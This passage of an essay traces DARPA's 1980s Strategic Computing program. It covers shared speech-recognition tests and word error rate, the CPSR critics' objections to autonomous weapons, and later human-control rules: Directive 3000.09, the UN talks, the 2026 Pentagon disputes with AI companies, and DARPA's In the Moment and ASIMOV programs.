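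In May and June 2025 Saab, the Swedish aircraft maker, and Helsing, a German defense company, tested an AI system in a Gripen E fighter. The system flew the aircraft in simulated long-range combat, once against a real Gripen D, and signaled when the pilot should fire. The setting resembles that of the Pilot's Associate, but there is no well-documented link between the two projects through people or software. The newer system also relies on learning from practice, whereas the Pilot's Associate relied mainly on rules written by people.

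### How speech recognition improved

Speech recognition has a stronger connection to Strategic Computing. According to the Good Science Project, the 1983 plan called for systems that could understand 10,000 words in an office and 500 in a noisy place. The office systems would serve Battle Management, and those for noisy places would serve the Pilot's Associate.

The researchers combined two kinds of statistics. They divided English into 48 basic sounds plus silence, and used a method called a hidden Markov model to estimate how likely a recording was if the speaker had said a particular series of sounds. This could not distinguish "right" from "write", so they also counted how often words occurred together. "Turn right" is common, while "turn write" is not. For a recording A, the system looked for the series of words W that gave the highest value of:

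P(A | W) × P(W)

The first term is the probability of the recording if the speaker said those words, and the second is the probability of anyone saying those words in that order. Researchers at IBM and Carnegie Mellon developed this approach in the 1970s, before Strategic Computing began.

The program helped researchers extend speech recognition to larger vocabularies. In January 1986 Carnegie Mellon demonstrated a system that could recognize 250 words in continuous speech from any speaker. By 1987 it could handle 1,000 words with 95 percent accuracy, though processing took ten times as long as the speech itself. Texas Instruments had a 200-word system that pilots were testing in F-16s. Roland and Shiman report that systems with 10,000 words were running by the end of the program, which met the office's target.

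Eight contractors were working on continuous speech for Battle Management alone, so DARPA needed a fair way to compare their approaches. Vocabulary size was not enough, because a system with a 10,000-word vocabulary could still misidentify most of those words, and one laboratory's speakers might be much easier to understand than another's.

### A shared test based on naval questions

In the late 1980s the teams began using a common collection of recordings called Resource Management. About 160 people read more than 21,000 sentences aloud, using a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. The sentences were questions and commands about ships, like those an officer might put to FRESH.

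Each team trained its system on one set of recordings, for which it had the correct transcripts. The National Bureau of Standards, a government laboratory now called NIST, held back other recordings for testing. Teams ran their systems on these and returned the results to the laboratory, which scored them all in the same way. Holding back the test recordings made it harder to get a good score by adjusting a system to particular sentences. Because the laboratory did the scoring, teams could not choose which mistakes to count.

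The main score was the word error rate. Scoring software lined up the system's output with the correct transcript, called the reference, and counted the fewest changes needed to turn one into the other:

Word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the reference

Suppose the speaker said, "Show me all carriers that can reach Pearl Harbor tomorrow," and the system produced, "Show me carrier that can reach the Pearl Harbor tomorrow." The system deleted "all", substituted "carrier" for "carriers" and inserted "the". Three errors in a ten-word reference give a word error rate of 30 percent. The rate can exceed 100 percent if a system inserts enough words.

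The measure gives every error the same weight. The three mistakes in this example hardly change the meaning. If the system had made only one mistake, transcribing "can" as "can't", its error rate would have been 10 percent, but it would have reversed the meaning of the request.

Scores also depended on how much information a system had about word order. Carnegie Mellon's Sphinx, one of the best early systems, got 96 percent of the words right with statistics on which words followed each other, 94 percent with only a list of permitted word pairs, and 71 percent with neither. A fair comparison therefore needed the same grammar rules as well as the same recordings.

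The test was also easier than real use, because people reading a sentence aloud seldom hesitate or change their minds halfway through. The Navy built an unclassified imitation of the FRESH database, partly to study the difference between read and spontaneous speech. Larson had people question this database in their own words and identified more than 600 words that a command system might need to recognize.

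### The method spreads, and its critics

Even Jack Schwartz, who cut DARPA's spending on AI, increased funding for speech research. Roland and Shiman note that speech researchers were making important progress on standard tests at the time. DARPA and NIST later moved to harder tests, including ones based on dictated newspaper articles, telephone conversations and questions about air travel.

They also adapted the method to other fields. In 1992 they started the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), in which teams searched the same large collection of documents for the same topics. Nobody could read the whole collection for every topic, so judges read the documents that the systems had ranked highest and decided which were relevant. NIST then scored each system by how many relevant documents it found and how highly it ranked them.

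Translation was harder to score because a sentence can have many good translations. DARPA at first relied on human judges, who were slow and expensive. In 2002 IBM researchers, with some DARPA funding, introduced BLEU, a score based on how many short sequences of words a computer's translation shares with human translations. Developers could now test a change in minutes. But the score could be misleading. In a 2005 NIST test of Arabic-to-English translation, the system that human judges ranked first came sixth by BLEU.

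Critics also argued that shared tests encouraged researchers to make small improvements to existing methods. In 1996 the speech researchers Hervé Bourlard, Hynek Hermansky and Nelson Morgan made this case in a provocatively titled paper, *Towards Increasing Speech Recognition Error Rates*. A new method often performs worse at first than one refined over years, so researchers who need a better score on the next test have good reason to stay with the older one. Schwartz had made a similar complaint on a visit to Carnegie Mellon. When researchers there showed him measurements of three years' progress in speech, language and navigation, he replied that he "didn't see any new ideas".

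The history of neural networks gives some support to both sides, because the tests may have helped to delay their adoption for speech but also made their success hard to dispute. Bourlard and Morgan were already using neural networks for speech around 1990, but most leading groups kept refining the older statistical methods for another two decades. In 2011 Microsoft researchers used much larger networks to cut the error rate on a standard telephone-speech test by about a third. Other groups knew the test well enough to see how large the improvement was, and many soon changed their methods.

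Small improvements also combined to cut error rates in transcribing telephone conversations from over 40 percent in the mid-1990s to about 6 percent in 2016, close to those of professional transcribers. DARPA and NIST made it harder to specialize in one task by introducing new tests as the old ones became too easy.

Shared tests work best when people can agree on the right answer beforehand. They can usually agree on what a speaker said, but not on the best way to redeploy a fleet or escape an attack, where the result also depends on what the enemy does. This made it much harder to judge advice from FRESH or the Pilot's Associate than to measure how fast the systems produced it.

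## Autonomous weapons and human control: the objections of the 1980s and the later rules

Naval officers could ignore FRESH's recommendations, and a fighter pilot could have ignored the Pilot's Associate. But DARPA's planners also imagined machines that would act without human approval. In their October 1983 plan, they wrote that instead of simple guided missiles, the military might launch "completely autonomous land, sea, and air vehicles" on long reconnaissance and attack missions.

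The planners also discussed defense against nuclear missiles as an extreme example of a hard problem, though they did not make it one of the program's applications. They thought such a defense would have to react so quickly that it would probably require "almost complete reliance" on automated systems, even though the decisions would be complex and unpredictable. They added that commanders were particularly worried about using autonomous systems as peace turned into war, when the rules for opening fire can change quickly.

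The planners knew that existing computers coped badly with surprises. They described a radar from a recent war that its designers had expected to track aircraft through any maneuver. The enemy, who owned the same radar, sent aircraft in groups of four that split up in different directions as they came over the horizon. The radar kept pointing at the middle of the group until it had lost all four. Forces in the field could not change the software, and fixing it back home took several days. DARPA set out to build more adaptable computers. Programmers could change an expert system's rules quickly, and the system could show how it had reached a decision.

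### The critics' argument

Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility began in October 1981 as an electronic discussion group at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto. Its members were worried about nuclear war and the part that computers might play in starting one. Three of them wrote a detailed critique of DARPA's plan: Severo Ornstein, a computer engineer, Brian Smith, a computer scientist and philosopher, and Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist. The argument of Ornstein, Smith and Suchman (1985), in *The "Strategic Computing Plan"*, runs roughly as follows:

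1. Weapons are getting faster and more powerful, so a mistake does more harm and leaves less time to correct it.
2. Faster battles push commanders to rely on computers, but existing computers cannot handle surprises, and people cannot keep up without computers. DARPA's solution is to automate more of the decisions.
3. Any computer program, with or without AI, responds properly only to a limited range of situations.
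4. War keeps producing situations that nobody foresaw, as DARPA itself emphasized.
5. Warning systems already give false alarms. People with judgment and common sense have caught them, because so far they have had enough time.

More automation would therefore remove the main safeguard just where a mistake would be worst.

American warning systems had raised false alarms over a rising moon and a flock of geese. A failing chip had put random numbers into a message about how many missiles were on their way, and an operator had loaded a training tape onto the wrong drive. The Soviet Union had at least one similar case. In September 1983, a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a satellite warning of five American missiles was false. The critics could not have known about this because it became public only in the 1990s.

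The three critics explained why programs fail in this way with the example of giving a friend directions to your house. You leave out fallen trees and flat tires because your friend will know how to deal with them. Nobody can predict what everyday knowledge the trip will require, so the critics doubted that anyone could write it all down as rules. They wrote that the expert systems of the time had less common sense than a small child.

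They did not object to the technology base or to military projects as such, and they did not think that people would necessarily do better than machines. They wrote that in some situations "there may simply be no way" to decide reliably, and that the only remedy was political. Other members of the group went further and, according to Roland and Shiman, warned of "killer robots", asked whether the ALV would soon become a robot tank, and asked how it would recognize friendly soldiers or children in its path.

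### An argument in the Senate

The critics' best evidence of overconfidence came from DARPA's director, Robert Cooper. In April 1984 he and other officials appeared before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee to discuss the Strategic Defense Initiative. They admitted that a laser in space would have to hit Soviet missiles so soon after launch that the White House might have no time to decide, and a computer might have to decide instead.

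According to the Los Angeles Times report that Ornstein, Smith and Suchman quoted, Senator Paul Tsongas said, "Perhaps we should run R2-D2 for President in the 1990s." Senator Joseph Biden asked what would happen if the president made a mistake and provoked a real Soviet attack. Cooper replied, "We might have the technology so he couldn't make a mistake." Biden said this had convinced him that he did not want Cooper running the program. Roland and Shiman word Biden's reply differently, but the meaning is the same.

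Roland and Shiman report that Cooper and his superior at the Pentagon, Richard DeLauer, thought the missile-defense program would not work and would take money from better research. Cooper made his remark while defending the president's policy under hostile questioning, so it is weak evidence of what DARPA intended to build. It still did a lot of damage because it expressed the belief that the critics feared.

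### What the program's defenders could answer

The plan itself contained a reply to these objections, since it described most of the new machines as "capable associates" that would take over routine work and leave people free to set objectives and make judgments. Two of the three applications gave advice, and the third was a scout vehicle. The planners could also point out that pilots and commanders were already receiving more information than they could use, and that their existing computers were rigid, like the radar, so rejecting the new machines would not leave decisions to calm human deliberation.

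Most computer scientists did not join the dispute. They welcomed the money and regarded the exaggerated claims as DARPA's problem. According to Roland and Shiman, the critics' opposition made the program more credible in the Pentagon.

Two respected engineers shared some of the critics' technical doubts. In 1984 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, endorsed the program's applications, but Frederick Brooks and Robert Everett dissented in part. Brooks had led software development for IBM's System/360 computers, and Everett ran MITRE, a defense research organization. Neither thought AI was as far along as the plan suggested. Brooks feared "wasting a generation of our brightest young scientists" on problems that were not ready to be solved.

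### How the argument has held up

The worst fears about Strategic Computing proved wrong. The program produced no autonomous weapons, and the ALV had trouble even with shadows on a road. Roland and Shiman give little support to the suspicion that the program was a cover for the Strategic Defense Initiative. They describe Cooper and DeLauer moving missile-defense research out of DARPA and into the Initiative's own office. About $1.6 billion of that office's first $2 billion was for research that various agencies were already doing.

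The reply that most of the systems only gave advice was accurate, but a person with only seconds to decide and no independent information is not much of a check on a computer. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries operated by human crews shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. A Defense Science Board review found that the system worked largely automatically and that its crews had learned to trust it.

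The premise about common sense is out of date. The three critics were right that nobody would write it down as rules, but today's large models have learned a great deal of it from text and images. They can give sensible advice about a fallen tree or a flat tire. The critics also listed fully automatic translation among the field's broken promises, but it is now routine.

The points about reliability and time have held up better. Good answers to everyday questions do not show how a model will behave when an enemy is trying to deceive it. The radar's designers had tested it too, but not against a tactic that nobody had yet thought of. If many weapons run the same model, an enemy who finds one weakness can use it against all of them. A more capable model does not give its operators more time, and may leave them less if it acts faster than the system it replaces.

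The 1985 argument applies mainly when the military uses a model to fire on an alarm, which removes a check. It leaves room for a good deal of military AI, such as a model that gives people an extra check by flagging that an alarm looks like a moonrise.

### The Pentagon's directive

The Pentagon adopted a policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reported at the time that the directive was meant to reduce the risk of failures that lead a weapon to attack the wrong target. The directive's list of possible causes includes human error, coding errors, enemy cyber attacks and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield", the critics' main concern in 1985.

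The directive's central rule is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander's decision about where, when and against what to use a weapon can be enough to meet this rule, so a person does not have to approve every shot. The U.S. Department of Defense also requires a demonstration that the weapon is reliable under realistic conditions, and those who use it must follow the law of war.

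Senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Others are exempt, including supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks. The exemption is understandable, because a gun that shoots down incoming missiles is useless if it has to wait for an order. But it relaxes the review in the cases where people have the least time to notice a mistake.

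A January 2023 revision of the directive made clearer which weapons need the extra review. An official quoted by DoD ManTech, a Pentagon manufacturing program, called it "a clarification, not a major change." The directive does not ban fully autonomous weapons, though many people assume it does. Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon office responsible for the policy, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system," according to Breaking Defense (2023).

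In June 2026 a national security memorandum from President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the policy had never had a fixed schedule for revision. It also argues that the military should treat the whole chain of software that leads to a strike as a weapon system. That would cover some software that formally only gives advice.

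Senator Ruben Gallego's office quoted one of the memorandum's aims, to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would protect troops and allies if the update shortened testing or weakened human judgment. His worry was reasonable, since the requirement for realistic tests is one of the directive's few direct protections against the failures the 1985 critics described.

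Congress was drafting its own rules at about the same time, and a Senate panel had approved some by July (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). In October, Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. By early December, an internal memo had set deadlines for planning it (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

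### The United Nations talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2019 they agreed on guiding principles that are not legally binding. In 2023 they gave a group of experts until the treaty's 2026 review conference to work out elements of an agreement.

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants binding limits on autonomous weapons. Since 2021 it has recommended banning those whose effects people cannot adequately predict and those that target people. During the conference, its *Autonomous weapons* (2026) repeated the call for human control.

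| Source | Wording | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Binding within the Pentagon, which can revise or waive it |
| UN guiding principles, 2019 | "Human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons systems must be retained" | None |
| ICRC, 2026 | "meaningful human control over the use of force" | None, but the Red Cross wants a treaty |

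These phrases set different requirements. Responsibility can mean only that someone answers for the result afterwards. Judgment can come hours before an attack, when a commander decides to launch the weapon. Control suggests that someone can still affect what the weapon does, though governments disagree about how much control is enough. Governments also lack a common definition of the weapons themselves, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

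The conference ended on November 21, 2026, with a promise to develop new rules within two years, but left open whether they would be binding. Farge (2026) reports in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* that around 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Russia's objections to the rules of procedure had forced some formal meetings to be cancelled. The conference's Swiss chair called the deal a significant achievement, but many human rights groups were disappointed.

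All 128 member states must agree to any outcome of the talks, so a single government can block a treaty. Some observers want to move the negotiations elsewhere, as governments did when they banned antipersonnel landmines in 1997. That would probably produce a stronger text, but the main military powers could refuse to sign it.

### AI companies and the Pentagon

In the 1980s DARPA paid for most of the AI it hoped to use. By 2026 the Pentagon was buying the most capable models from companies, which could set conditions on their use. In February it demanded that Anthropic, whose models it used on classified networks, allow any lawful use. Anthropic refused to drop two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, left open the possibility of such weapons in the future but argued that current models were not reliable enough to run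 them. The critics of the 1980s had made a similar argument about expert systems.

Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate order against the company.

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Trump's order. The contract forbids using OpenAI's models to direct autonomous weapons independently wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI said the contract refers to the rules in force when it was signed, so a later, looser directive would not weaken it. It also said its models would run only in the cloud, not aboard weapons. But the 2023 directive did not ban any particular weapon, so the contract's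 wording alone is a weaker limit than the one Anthropic wanted.

The Pentagon's main objection was that a private company should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. This objection is serious because voters can replace a government but not a company's managers. However, it does not address reliability, since a lawful use can still depend on a model that will fail.

### DARPA's research on delegating decisions

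DARPA's own In the Moment program, announced in 2022, addresses part of this question. It studies when people should let software make difficult decisions that have no agreed right answer. One example is battlefield triage, where experienced medics disagree about whom to treat first when there are too many casualties.

Researchers measure how closely such a program's choices match those of a particular person whom others trust, because they cannot simply count its errors as they do in speech recognition. They then show people sets of decisions, without saying whether a human or a program made them, and ask which decision-maker they would rely on.

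This is a sensible way to test a program when there are no right answers, but it measures trust more directly than reliability. The Patriot crews also trusted their system. A program could imitate a good medic in every test and still behave strangely in a situation the tests did not include.

A second program, ASIMOV, began in 2024. Its researchers are developing ways to measure how ethically difficult a military situation is and how well an autonomous system could follow human values in it. ASIMOV does not build weapons. If it succeeds, it could give officials a more definite criterion than "appropriate" judgment, although they would still have to decide what score is acceptable.

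### Who took part in both debates

Suchman is the clearest personal link between the two periods. She later joined the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who want limits on autonomous weapons. In April 2016 she addressed government experts at the UN talks in Geneva. She argued that distinguishing fighters from civilians, as the law of war requires soldiers to do, depends on understanding the particular situation, which nobody can fully specify in advance. She, Ornstein and Smith had made much the same point about directions to a friend's house.

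In 2018 she also helped write a letter from academics supporting Google employees who opposed Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone video. Google decided not to renew its contract.

Other critics also preserved a record of the earlier debate. In 1987, computer scientists at the University of California, Irvine, designed an undergraduate course on military computing and its limits. They describe it in *Computing, research, and war*, which discusses Strategic Computing and cites work by Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility. Jon Jacky has put his 1980s articles against military AI online. He says in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons* that he collected them "out of personal and historical interest."

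Suchman's work shows that the criticism continued, but not that it shaped the rules. No documented link connects the 1985 article to Directive 3000.09 or to the UN's guiding principles. The phrase "killer robots" appears in both debates, but science fiction alone could explain that. The Pentagon had its own reasons to worry about unreliable weapons, including the Patriot shootdowns, so its officials could have reached the same conclusions without reading the critics.
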